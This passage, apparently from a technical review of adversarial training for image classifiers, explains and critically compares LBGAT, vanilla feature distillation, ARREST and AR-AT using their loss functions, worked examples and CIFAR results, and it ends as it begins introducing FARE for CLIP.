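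The last part is the clean network's ordinary cross-entropy, with weight $\gamma$. Cui and colleagues set this weight to 1 in their experiments. (They write $\beta$ for it and $\alpha$ for the TRADES weight.) Each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 images with their labels.
2. Use PGD to make an attacked copy of each image.
3. Compute the clean network's logits for the originals and the robust network's logits for the attacked copies.
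4. Compute the cross-entropy from the clean network's output and the squared difference from both outputs.
5. Update the weights of both networks by gradient descent on the total.

The cross-entropy depends only on the clean network's weights, so its gradient with respect to the robust network's weights is zero. The squared difference depends on both sets of weights, so its gradient updates both networks.

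| Term | Changes the robust network | Changes the clean network |
|---|---|---|
| Squared difference between logits | Yes | Yes in LBGAT, no in BGAT |
| Cross-entropy on the original image | No | Yes |

The copying therefore runs in both directions. In the dog example, the squared difference would lower the clean network's dog and cat logits by 1.33 and 1.00 and raise its truck logit by 1.67, the opposite of its effect on the robust network. The cross-entropy would raise dog by 0.19 and lower cat by 0.18. Together they would lower dog by 1.15 and cat by 1.18 and raise truck by 1.66. At this point in training, the clean network would become somewhat less confident as its logits moved part of the way towards the robust network's.

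The cross-entropy also prevents a trivial solution. Without it, both networks could output zero for every class and every image, and the squared difference would be zero. But equal logits for ten classes give a cross-entropy of $\log 10$, or about 2.30, which training can easily reduce by separating the classes.

The second network need not add much computation. Cui and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as the clean network and a WideResNet-34-10 as the robust one. For each batch, a ten-step attack already requires ten forward and backward passes through the WideResNet, while the much smaller ResNet-18 needs only one.

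### Do a clean network's class relations suit a robust one?

LBGAT assumes that the similarities a clean network learns between classes are also useful to a robust network. This is plausible for dogs and cats, because they have similar shapes, which a small perturbation does not change. But a clean network may also rate two classes as similar because of a faint texture that an attacker can erase or imitate. The robust network would then have to reproduce logits that depend on a texture missing from the image it receives.

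In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Suppose the clean network's score is $+g$ for every positive example and $-g$ for every negative one, and the attack leaves only the strong feature informative. When that feature is positive, the target is $+g$ in 95% of cases and $-g$ in the other 5%, so the output that minimises the squared error is the average target, $0.95g - 0.05g = 0.9g$. The robust network is slightly less confident than the clean one and still misclassifies the 5%. Copying logits cannot restore information that the attack has removed, so any gain has to come from images where robust features are sufficient but ordinary adversarial training uses them poorly.

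Cui and colleagues give a different argument for why the robust network should keep its clean accuracy. PGD searches within the perturbation limit around the original image for an attacked image with high loss. Once adversarial training has converged, they say, the robust network's loss on the attacked image is always larger than its loss on the original. Training the network to classify the attacked image correctly should therefore make it classify the original correctly too.

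This does not always follow when there are more than two classes. Suppose the first class is correct, and the robust network's probabilities are (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) for the attacked image and (0.42, 0.50, 0.08) for the original. The cross-entropy is higher on the attacked image (0.92 against 0.87), as the argument requires, yet the network classifies the attacked image correctly and the original wrongly. The argument holds if the correct class has a probability above 0.5 on the attacked image, because its probability on the original is at least as high, so the network also classifies the original correctly.

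PGD also finds only an approximate maximum, so the original image can sometimes have a higher loss than the adversarial one. The loss in the argument is the cross-entropy, while LBGAT trains the robust network on the squared difference between its logits and those of the clean network, so a lower cross-entropy on the original image does not mean that the two networks' logits are closer there.

The larger problem is that the same reasoning applies to plain adversarial training, which also pulls attacked images into their correct classes but still loses much clean accuracy. The reasoning also concerns training images, while clean accuracy is measured on test images. It therefore cannot explain why LBGAT does better. A more likely reason is that the clean logits are a softer and more informative target than a bare label. Replacing the logits with labels that spread a little probability evenly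 over the wrong classes would help separate these two effects, because such labels are soft but carry no information about which classes resemble each other. Cui and colleagues report no such test.

### Results under AutoAttack

For their main results, Cui and colleagues combined LBGAT with TRADES. They replaced the cross-entropy in the TRADES loss with the LBGAT loss and kept the KL term between the robust network's predictions on clean and adversarial images, with weight $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the KL term disappears. All the networks in this table are WideResNet-34-10s, and the perturbation limit is 0.031.

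| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.64% | 48.11% | 62.37% | 22.24% |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT + TRADES, $\beta = 0$ | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
| LBGAT + TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

At $\beta = 0$, the combination has 3.30 points more clean accuracy than TRADES at $\beta = 6$ on CIFAR-10 and 13.53 points more on CIFAR-100. Its robust accuracy is higher by 0.22 and 0.18 points, differences too small to count as gains. The CIFAR-100 network that Cui and colleagues released scored 70.25% clean and 27.16% robust accuracy, and the robust score differs from the published figure by more than half of the 0.18-point lead.

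Lowering the TRADES weight $\beta$ could not have produced LBGAT's results. On CIFAR-10, LBGAT reaches 88.22% clean accuracy. Linear interpolation between the two TRADES results gives 48.6% robust accuracy at that clean accuracy, and LBGAT's robust accuracy is more than four points higher. On CIFAR-100, LBGAT beats TRADES at $\beta = 1$ by 7.66 points of clean accuracy and 4.81 points of robust accuracy.

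LBGAT's CIFAR-10 result looks weaker against better-tuned baselines. The WideResNet-34-10 that Yang, Kong and Kim trained with plain adversarial training had about 87.0% clean accuracy and 53.98% accuracy under AutoAttack. Compared with that network, LBGAT gains 1.2 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.1 points of robust accuracy, so it only trades one for the other. LBGAT might also improve with their training recipe, but the published figures do not show whether it would. The CIFAR-100 gain is much larger and harder to attribute to tuning.

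LBGAT closed about 30% of the gap in clean accuracy between TRADES at $\beta = 6$ and a normally trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and about 61% on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training images each, so its labels provide less of the information a network needs, and the clean logits may make up for more of it. That would fit the idea that relations between classes matter, though two datasets are not enough to confirm it.

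On CIFAR-10, restoring the KL term at $\beta = 6$ lowers clean accuracy by 6.24 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.28. On CIFAR-100 it lowers clean accuracy by 9.60 points and raises robust accuracy by 2.29, but the resulting network still beats TRADES at the same weight by 3.93 points in clean accuracy and 2.47 in robust accuracy. Cui and colleagues conclude from these results that guidance from a clean network can improve robustness as well as clean accuracy.

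LBGAT also improves results when added to adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a different kind of method that perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training. In later CIFAR-100 results from training at 8/255, Cui and colleagues list 60.38% clean accuracy and 28.86% accuracy under AutoAttack for AWP alone. Adding LBGAT raises each figure by less than two points, to 62.31% and 30.44%.

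### Weaker attacks exaggerate the robustness gain

Under 20-step PGD, the combination at $\beta = 0$ leads TRADES at $\beta = 6$ by 0.94 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 points on CIFAR-100. Under AutoAttack, those leads shrink to 0.22 and 0.18 points, so PGD results alone overstate how much robustness LBGAT adds. The smaller leads do not suggest severe gradient masking, since the network keeps most of its measured accuracy under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack.

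Cui and colleagues also ran transfer attacks, in which an attacker computes the perturbation on one network and applies it to another. With a normally trained network as the source, LBGAT kept 68.35% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and TRADES at $\beta = 6$ kept 55.52%, a lead of 12.83 points. This lead came almost entirely from LBGAT's higher clean accuracy, as the attack lowered LBGAT's accuracy by 1.68 points and that of TRADES by 0.99.

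When the perturbations came from a robust network, LBGAT's accuracy fell by 19.76 points to 50.27% and TRADES's by 14.84 points to 41.67%. The drops are not strictly comparable, because LBGAT faced perturbations from TRADES and TRADES faced perturbations from LBGAT. But they do not support the idea that LBGAT resists transferred perturbations better once its higher clean accuracy is taken into account.

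On Tiny ImageNet, with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the combination at $\beta = 0$ had 47.80% clean accuracy, compared with 38.51% for TRADES at $\beta = 6$. Under 20-step PGD, their accuracies were 14.31% and 13.48%. Cui and colleagues give no AutoAttack results for this dataset, and a PGD lead of less than a point could easily disappear under AutoAttack.

### Changing the parts of the loss

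Cui and colleagues tested the effect of adding an ordinary cross-entropy term for the robust network to LBGAT on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.22% to 88.35%, but accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 57.55% to 55.50%.

A possible reason is that, as in the dog example, the label lowers the cat logit while the clean logits raise it, so the robust network has to compromise between two targets. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, but it shows that the label added almost nothing to clean accuracy once the clean logits were present. The loss of robustness may be smaller than the 2.05 points measured under PGD, since LBGAT's lead over TRADES on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.94 points to 0.22 under AutoAttack.

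This experiment did not change the squared error. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared matching logits with matching probabilities in a related setting, where student networks learned to copy an adversarially trained teacher from clean images only. Matching logits with an absolute-difference loss consistently passed on more robustness than matching probabilities with the KL divergence, by 25 points for one teacher. This may not hold for LBGAT, because its clean network, unlike these teachers, is not robust. The two kinds of loss also overlap, because *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a later paper by Cui and others, splits the KL divergence into a weighted squared error and a cross-entropy.

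Keeping the two networks separate may also help, by letting the robust network benefit from clean images without processing them. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), Xie and Yuille found that training a single network on both clean and attacked images can reduce its robustness. A model trained on a mixture of the two had 20.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack, and removing the clean images from training raised this to 39.2%. In LBGAT at $\beta = 0$, the robust network trains only on attacked images and learns about clean ones through the other network's logits.

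### Is learning the clean network better than fixing it?

Cui and colleagues also compared BGAT and LBGAT with plain adversarial training, without any part of TRADES. Each figure is an average over two training runs, and robust accuracy is again measured under 20-step PGD.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.82% | 52.87% | 60.90% | 27.46% |
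| BGAT | 89.00% | 55.40% | 67.72% | 30.20% |
| LBGAT | 87.08% | 56.60% | 66.29% | 34.30% |

Both methods beat plain adversarial training on every measure. LBGAT has higher robust accuracy than BGAT but lower clean accuracy, as expected if a learned clean network is less accurate but provides targets that a robust network can reach.

But the two methods also used different clean networks. BGAT's fixed network was an ensemble of a WideResNet and an InceptionResNetV2, while LBGAT's learned network was a single ResNet-18. The ensemble is larger and probably more accurate, which could by itself explain BGAT's higher clean accuracy. Its combined logits may also be harder to match under attack. A fair comparison would use the same architecture for both, such as a fixed ResNet-18 against a learned one. Without that comparison, the 4.10-point gain in PGD accuracy on CIFAR-100 cannot be attributed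 to joint training alone.

### Two sets of results for the same loss

At $\beta = 0$, the combination of LBGAT and TRADES has the same loss as LBGAT alone. The results should agree apart from random variation, but they do not:

| Dataset | LBGAT alone: clean / PGD | LBGAT + TRADES, $\beta = 0$: clean / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.08% / 56.60% | 88.22% / 57.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.29% / 34.30% | 70.03% / 33.01% |
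| Tiny ImageNet | 36.50% / 14.00% | 47.80% / 14.31% |

Chance is an unlikely cause, so something else in the training must differ. The CIFAR figures are averages over two runs, and BGAT shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy rises from 67.72% to 71.27% and its PGD accuracy falls from 30.20% to 28.70%.

The most likely candidate is the attack that produces the training images. Plain LBGAT uses PGD with the correct labels, while the TRADES attack maximises the KL divergence and does not use the labels. Cui and colleagues based part of their released code on the TRADES code, so the combined version may have kept the TRADES attack even with the KL term switched off, though the paper does not state this.

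The two attacks differ most on images that the network already misclassifies. If it classifies a dog as a cat, PGD with the label pushes the image further from "dog". The TRADES attack pushes it away from "cat", possibly back towards "dog", which makes the training image easier. Clean accuracy should therefore benefit most on the datasets where the network makes the most mistakes. The gaps in clean accuracy follow that order, with 1.14 points on CIFAR-10, 3.74 on CIFAR-100 and 11.30 on Tiny ImageNet. This agrees with the explanation but does not prove it, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

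Whatever the cause, LBGAT alone accounts for a good part of the gain in clean accuracy over plain adversarial training. It provides 5.39 of the combined version's 9.13-point gain on CIFAR-100 and 5.85 of 17.15 on Tiny ImageNet, but only 0.26 of 1.40 on CIFAR-10. The comparison with TRADES is safer because both methods use the TRADES attack. Measuring what the clean logits contribute would require training a network on images from the TRADES attack with ordinary labels and comparing it with LBGAT on the same images.

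## Copying or aligning features: vanilla feature distillation, ARREST and AR-AT

LBGAT compares the logits of two networks, while three later methods compare the outputs of an earlier layer, called features. A ResNet-18 reduces each image to 512 features, and its final linear layer combines these into one logit per class. Vanilla feature distillation (2022) and ARREST (2023) copy the features of a clean network. AR-AT (2024) uses a single network and aligns its features for an attacked image with its features for the original.

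### Why match the layer before the logits

Different features can produce the same logits. If a class's logit is the sum of two features, the values (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give a logit of 4. A loss on the features can distinguish these cases, unlike a loss on the logits. With 512 features and ten logits, the features can change in at least 502 independent directions without affecting any logit. Copying features therefore constrains the robust network much more than copying logits does, although some of what it copies doesn't affect the clean network's predictions.

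Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of guidance in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*. They finetuned a normally trained WideResNet-34-10 on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10 and penalised its distance from a frozen copy of the original network.

| What the penalty compares | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
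|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no penalty) | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| Logits | 87.45% | 49.62% |
| Attention maps (features summed over channels) | 87.70% | 49.05% |
| Features | 88.52% | 50.20% |

The penalty on features improved both clean accuracy and robustness, while the penalty on logits improved only robustness. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a loss on the logits constrains the features weakly because it affects them only indirectly. Tuning may also have contributed, since they took the weights for logits (1) and attention maps (2) from earlier papers, used 50 for features, and report no search for a better logit weight.

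### What happens to fragile features

Like its logits, a clean network's features may depend on a faint texture that an attacker can change. Suppose one feature is 1 when the texture is present, and an attack can turn it into −1. A robust network that copies this feature at strength $s$ computes $s$ for the original image and $-s$ for the attacked one, but the target is 1 in both cases. If the squared error on the original image counts $w$ times as much as the error on the attacked image, the total is

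$$w(1-s)^2 + (1+s)^2$$

For $w \ge 1$, the best strength is $s = (w-1)/(w+1)$. With equal weights, this is zero, so the network drops the feature and loses whatever clean accuracy it provided. With $w = 3$, the network copies the feature at half strength, which reduces the error on the original image from 1 to 0.25 but raises the error on the attacked image from 1 to 2.25. The network can avoid this trade-off only if a more robust feature of the image, such as an animal's outline, also predicts the texture.

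Logit matching has the same problem in a milder form, because a robust network may be able to reach the right logit through other features. A feature-matching loss penalises the network for every fragile feature it does not reproduce.

### Vanilla feature distillation

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Vanilla Feature Distillation for Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off in Adversarial Training*, set out to preserve these fragile features because they help to classify clean images. ("Vanilla" means normally trained.) Their method adds a penalty to an existing form of adversarial training:

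$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \big( \| h(x') - h_c(x) \|_2 + \| h(x) - h_c(x) \|_2 \big) \Big]$$

Here $h$ denotes the robust network's features and $h_c$ the clean network's. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the robustness term of the chosen method, such as the KL divergence in TRADES. The first distance pulls the robust network's features of the attacked image towards the clean network's features of the original. The second does the same for the robust network's features of the original image, which LBGAT does not compare.

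Both networks have the same architecture. Cao and colleagues first train the clean network on unmodified images and freeze it. For each batch, they compute the clean network's features for the original images and attack the robust network to create adversarial versions. They then compute the robust network's features for both versions of each image and update the robust network.

They trained ResNet-18 networks and tested them with 20-step PGD at 8/255:

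| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 PGD | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.1% | 53.5% | 56.0% | 25.4% |
| TRADES + LBGAT | 83.1% | 54.1% | 57.6% | 28.9% |
| TRADES + vanilla feature distillation | 87.5% | 54.7% | 67.3% | 30.1% |

The gain in clean accuracy over TRADES is large, but Cao and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack. Their other results suggest that PGD alone is too weak a test. A network trained with adversarial logit pairing and feature distillation had 52.6% accuracy under PGD but only 33.1% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose loss compares logits directly.

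The lead over LBGAT also depends on LBGAT's settings. Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, trained a ResNet-18 with LBGAT's default settings and obtained 65.87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. That result would shrink the lead on CIFAR-100 from 9.7 points to 1.4, although the comparison is across two papers.

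Cao and colleagues also found that the penalty gave the best clean and robust accuracy when applied to the last of a ResNet-18's four blocks, rather than to an earlier block or the logits. They suggest that the last block holds more information about the classes than the earlier blocks and more spatial detail than the logits. Raising the penalty's weight $\lambda$ increased clean accuracy but lowered robustness, which they attribute to the network's greater reliance on fragile features. Adding the penalty to MART raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.3% to 88.7% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.4% to 54.6%.

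### ARREST: starting from a clean network

LBGAT trains its robust network from random weights. ARREST, the method that Suzuki and colleagues propose, starts from a clean network and fine-tunes it on adversarial examples, so the features are close to their targets from the beginning. A penalty then limits how far they drift. If $\tilde x$ is the changed image used for training, the loss is

$$-\log p_y(\tilde x) + \lambda \, d\big(h(\tilde x), h_c(x)\big), \qquad d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{|u \cdot v|}{\|u\|_2 \, \|v\|_2}$$

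with $\lambda = 50$. The distance $d$ depends on the angle between two sets of features and ignores their lengths. For features (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is $1 - 24/25 = 0.04$, and doubling either set leaves it unchanged. The choice of distance made little difference, as squared and absolute errors gave clean and AutoAttack accuracies within about 0.2 points of these results.

Training takes four steps:

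1. Train a network on clean images for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and keep a frozen copy of it.
2. For each training image, measure the distance between the current network's features for the original and the frozen copy's.
3. If the distance is at or below a threshold, attack the image with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. If it is above the threshold, add random noise within the same limit instead.
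4. Compute the loss on the changed image and update the current network.

Steps 2 to 4 run for 20 epochs, but the switch to noise applies only in the first ten, to limit the loss of robustness.

### Noisy replay

Suzuki and colleagues call the switch to noise "noisy replay". The name comes from continual learning, in which a network that learns a new task may forget an old one. Replay means training the network again on examples from the old task. In ARREST the old task is classifying clean images, and the method returns to that task for any image whose features have drifted too far.

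The main results use a distance threshold of 0.134, which corresponds to an angle of 30 degrees. If the frozen copy's features are (3, 4) and the current ones are (4, 3), the distance is 0.04, which is below the threshold, so PGD attacks the image as usual. If the current features are (5, 0), the distance is 0.40, so the image receives noise instead. A higher threshold leads to more attacks and makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images.

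Replaying the clean images themselves, a simpler option, kept clean accuracy high but did not improve robust accuracy at all during fine-tuning. Suzuki and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the distributions of clean and adversarial images. Random noise reduces this difference by shifting the features slightly towards those of attacked images, without fooling the network.

### How much each part of ARREST contributes

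Suzuki and colleagues added the parts separately on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.71% / 44.19% | 87.14% / 44.04% |
| Fine-tuning only | 84.08% / 45.36% | 87.54% / 48.74% |
| Fine-tuning + feature penalty | 85.11% / 46.01% | 88.52% / 50.20% |
| Fine-tuning + noisy replay | 85.52% / 45.29% | 88.94% / 48.63% |
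| ARREST (all parts) | 86.63% / 46.14% | 90.24% / 50.20% |

Starting from a clean network barely improved clean accuracy. The feature penalty raised it by about one point on each architecture and also improved robustness. Adding noisy replay to the penalty raised clean accuracy by another 1.5 to 1.7 points without lowering accuracy under AutoAttack.

The gain in robustness over plain adversarial training is less certain, because the WideResNet baseline of 44.04% comes from RobustBench rather than from a network that Suzuki and colleagues trained with their own recipe. Compared with the WideResNet that Yang, Kong and Kim trained with plain adversarial training, ARREST has 3.2 points higher clean accuracy but 3.8 points lower robust accuracy.

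ARREST also trades robustness for clean accuracy when compared with LBGAT. Suzuki and colleagues list the released LBGAT networks at 88.22% clean and 52.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 70.25% and 26.73% on CIFAR-100. ARREST's CIFAR-100 network has 73.05% and 24.32%. On both datasets, ARREST gains between two and three points of clean accuracy and loses about as much robustness.

ARREST gave a clearer improvement when Suzuki and colleagues combined it with the extra images and labels used in robust self-training. Clean accuracy rose from 91.62% for robust self-training alone to 93.17%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 54.81% to 55.73%.

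To check that ARREST preserves features, Suzuki and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each robust network's features and the clean network's on unmodified test images. It was 0.255 after plain adversarial training, 0.753 after fine-tuning alone and 0.901 for ARREST. The first figure is hard to interpret because two networks trained from different random weights can learn the same features in a different order, which would make their similarity low even if both were equally useful. Comparing two clean networks with different random starts would show how much of the gap comes from this, but they don't report this comparison. The rise from 0.753 to 0.901 is better evidence that ARREST preserves features, because both of those networks started from the clean network's weights.

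In their work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues preserved most of the pretrained weights instead of the features. They ran one epoch of adversarial training to find the 5% of weights with the largest gradients, then updated only those. In a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, these weights received 67.7% of the total gradient. Sparse fine-tuning was more robust than full fine-tuning under all four attacks they used. The selected weights also matter for clean accuracy. Setting them to zero in a fully fine-tuned network cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%.

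### AR-AT and conflicting gradients

Waseda and colleagues asked whether one network could supply its own clean features. The simplest version trains the network to classify both the original and the attacked image, and adds a penalty on the distance between their features. This gave poor results, and they propose two causes.

Waseda and colleagues call the first one gradient conflict. Two losses conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, because a small gradient descent step on one then raises the other. They compared the gradient of the feature penalty with that of the two classification losses. The cosine similarity between them stayed near zero during training, and more than 40% of the network's parameters had conflicting gradients.

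These figures alone are weak evidence of a conflict, because two unrelated gradients in a space with millions of dimensions would also have a similarity near zero and disagree in sign on about half the parameters. The penalty can reduce the distance by moving either image's features towards the other's, and Waseda and colleagues ran a more informative experiment that trained each movement separately. The conflict was strong when they moved only the original image's features towards the attacked image's. It largely disappeared when they moved only the attacked image's features towards the original's.

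Suppose a feature is 1.0 for the original image and 0.2 for its attacked copy. A penalty on the squared difference pushes both values equally, so on its own it would bring them together at 0.6, improving the attacked value but degrading the original one. A stop-gradient prevents this degradation by treating the original's feature as a constant when the training algorithm computes the gradient. The penalty then pushes only the attacked value, towards 1.0. The original's feature can still change because the same weights produce both values, but the penalty no longer pushes it towards the attacked one.

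### Mixed normalisation statistics

The second proposed cause lies in the batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each channel's values, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale and shift. During training they use the current batch's statistics and keep running averages for use at test time.

Clean and attacked images have different statistics. If a channel averages 0 on clean images and 1 on attacked ones, and both update the same running average, that average settles near 0.5. The batch normalisation layer then centres neither correctly at test time. Waseda and colleagues found that the running means also fluctuated more in shared layers than in layers reserved for clean images. Mixed statistics may also explain why replaying clean images failed in ARREST, and why Xie and Yuille obtained more robust networks after removing clean images from training.

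During training, AR-AT therefore uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images and shares all other weights. Xie and Yuille had already used separate layers, but getting the best results from their network required knowing at test time whether an image was clean or attacked. AR-AT avoids this requirement by using the layers for attacked images on every test image.

For a ResNet-18 trained with AR-AT on CIFAR-10, switching to the normalisation layers for clean images at test time raised clean accuracy from 87.93% to 92.84% but cut accuracy under 20-step PGD from 52.13% to 1.98%. The network thus contains something close to an ordinary network trained on clean images, and AR-AT copies features from this part, which is not robust.

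### The full loss and the predictor head

AR-AT's last main component is a predictor head $g$, a small network with two linear layers. It takes the attacked image's features and tries to predict the original's, so the two sets of features no longer have to be equal. The attack changes from one epoch to the next, and the head can absorb some of this variation before it disturbs the classifier. For a single layer of features, the loss is

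$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -a \log p_y(x') - b \log \tilde p_y(x) + \lambda \, d\big( g(h(x')), \, \mathrm{sg}(\tilde h(x)) \big) \Big]$$

The tilde marks outputs computed with the normalisation layers for clean images, sg is the stop-gradient and $d$ is the cosine distance. The weight $a$ is the clean accuracy in the previous epoch, measured with those layers, and $b = 1 - a$. At 90% clean accuracy, the classification loss has a weight of 0.9 on the attacked image and 0.1 on the clean one, so training puts more weight on attacked images as clean accuracy rises.

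For each batch, Waseda and colleagues run ten-step PGD on the cross-entropy to make attacked copies of the images. They pass the originals and the copies through separate normalisation layers, compute the three terms, and update the network and the head. The final version applies the penalty to several layers in the last stage of the network, each with its own head. On a WideResNet-34-10, this gave 90.81% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 88.87% from matching only the layer before the logits. Accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

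### What the stop-gradient and separate normalisation add

Waseda and colleagues tested the two main remedies separately and together, without the predictor head and with the penalty on one layer. The entries are again clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
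|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93% / 46.50% | 86.25% / 41.17% | 60.23% / 19.66% | 61.70% / 20.72% |
| Yes | No | 82.47% / 45.21% | 86.60% / 42.04% | 61.55% / 20.15% | 61.82% / 19.76% |
| No | Yes | 84.35% / 47.96% | 87.13% / 47.31% | 62.41% / 22.45% | 62.72% / 24.32% |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51% / 49.30% | 88.27% / 47.98% | 67.04% / 22.25% | 67.87% / 24.46% |

Separate normalisation helps in every case and accounts for most of the gain in robustness. Adding the stop-gradient to it mainly improves clean accuracy, by about one point on CIFAR-10 and about five on CIFAR-100.

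Without separate normalisation, the stop-gradient helps little and sometimes does harm. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the similarity between the two gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, yet clean and robust accuracy both fell. Waseda and colleagues explain that the stop-gradient also weakens the penalty, so clean and attacked features drift further apart and the shared normalisation statistics fit both even less well. Gradient similarity is a poor predictor of accuracy. Separate normalisation alone raised the robust accuracy of the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 by 3.60 points while gradient similarity stayed at about zero.

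The predictor head has a smaller effect. When added to the other two remedies, it raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 86.29% and its accuracy under PGD from 51.46% to 52.40%. Without the stop-gradient, adding the head slightly lowered both accuracies.

### AR-AT's results

Waseda and colleagues report averages over five runs for the complete AR-AT method and for LBGAT. They also tried AR-AT with stochastic weight averaging, a general technique that averages a network's weights from different points in training.

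| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% / 48.54% | 84.33% / 51.75% | 54.74% / 23.60% | 57.61% / 26.88% |
| LBGAT | 85.00% / 48.85% | 88.19% / 52.56% | 65.87% / 23.19% | 68.17% / 26.92% |
| AR-AT | 87.82% / 49.02% | 90.89% / 50.77% | 67.51% / 23.38% | 72.51% / 24.18% |
| AR-AT + weight averaging | 86.44% / 50.28% | 90.06% / 54.03% | 67.17% / 24.36% | 72.37% / 27.31% |

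On ResNet-18, AR-AT has 2.82 points more clean accuracy than LBGAT on CIFAR-10 and 1.64 more on CIFAR-100, with almost equal robustness. On the WideResNet, it gains more clean accuracy but loses 1.79 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.74 on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. With weight averaging, AR-AT recovers these losses and beats LBGAT on both measures. But Waseda and colleagues did not apply weight averaging to LBGAT, which might also have improved.

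Training against a slightly stronger attack is another way to regain robustness. An AR-AT WideResNet trained with a perturbation limit of 9/255 had 89.83% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 52.60% accuracy under AutoAttack. The LBGAT network in the same comparison had 88.28% and 52.49%, so AR-AT's clean accuracy was about 1.5 points higher at nearly equal robustness.

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, AR-AT had 88.66% clean and 59.28% robust accuracy. MART was slightly more robust, at 59.89%, but its clean accuracy was 4.59 points lower.

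AR-AT took 15% more time per batch than plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18, while TRADES and LBGAT each took about 50% more. Waseda and colleagues attribute the difference to the attack used in TRADES and LBGAT, which maximises the KL divergence and so also needs the network's output for the original image. This supports the suspicion that Cui and colleagues' combined LBGAT networks trained on images from the TRADES attack. AR-AT's main limitation is that it depends on batch normalisation. Transformers usually have a different kind of normalisation layer, and Waseda and colleagues leave open whether the same separation would work in them.

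### Why guidance from a second network helps

The usual explanation for LBGAT is that the robust network learns from clean logits which classes resemble each other. Waseda and colleagues offer another explanation, based on the use of a separate network for clean images. Because that network has its own normalisation layers, clean and attacked images never share normalisation statistics. It also keeps their gradients apart, much as a stop-gradient does.

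This second point needs a qualification. LBGAT has no stop-gradient, so its clean logits also move towards the robust ones, but this movement changes only the clean network, not the robust network's response to clean images.

To test their explanation, Waseda and colleagues kept TRADES's single network but added a stop-gradient, separate normalisation and a classification loss on the attacked images. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way had 85.62% clean accuracy and 48.58% under AutoAttack, close to the 85.50% and 49.26% they measured for LBGAT in this experiment. Ordinary TRADES had 81.25% and 48.54%. Removing only the stop-gradient lowered clean accuracy to 82.13%, and removing only the separate normalisation lowered it to 80.90%.

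LBGAT's gain in clean accuracy therefore does not seem to require a full second set of weights. But the experiment does not rule out the usual justification, because the modified network still learns from its own predictions on clean images, and those also contain information about which classes are similar.

The results also suggest that clean and attacked features should not be made as similar as possible. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.9985 with the simple penalty, 0.9693 with TRADES, 0.9450 with AR-AT and 0.9236 with LBGAT. The simple penalty gave the highest similarity but lower clean and robust accuracy than AR-AT or LBGAT. A network can make an image's features resemble those of its attacked copy by making the features of all images more alike, which also makes the classes harder to tell apart.

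### FARE: the same idea in vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, has one encoder for images and another for text. It classifies a picture by comparing its image features with the features of phrases such as "A photo of a dog". An earlier defence, TeCoA, trained the image encoder adversarially on the labels of ImageNet, which distorted its features for other classes and tasks. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed FARE, which uses no labels and minimises

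$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \| h(x') - h_c(x) \|_2^2$$

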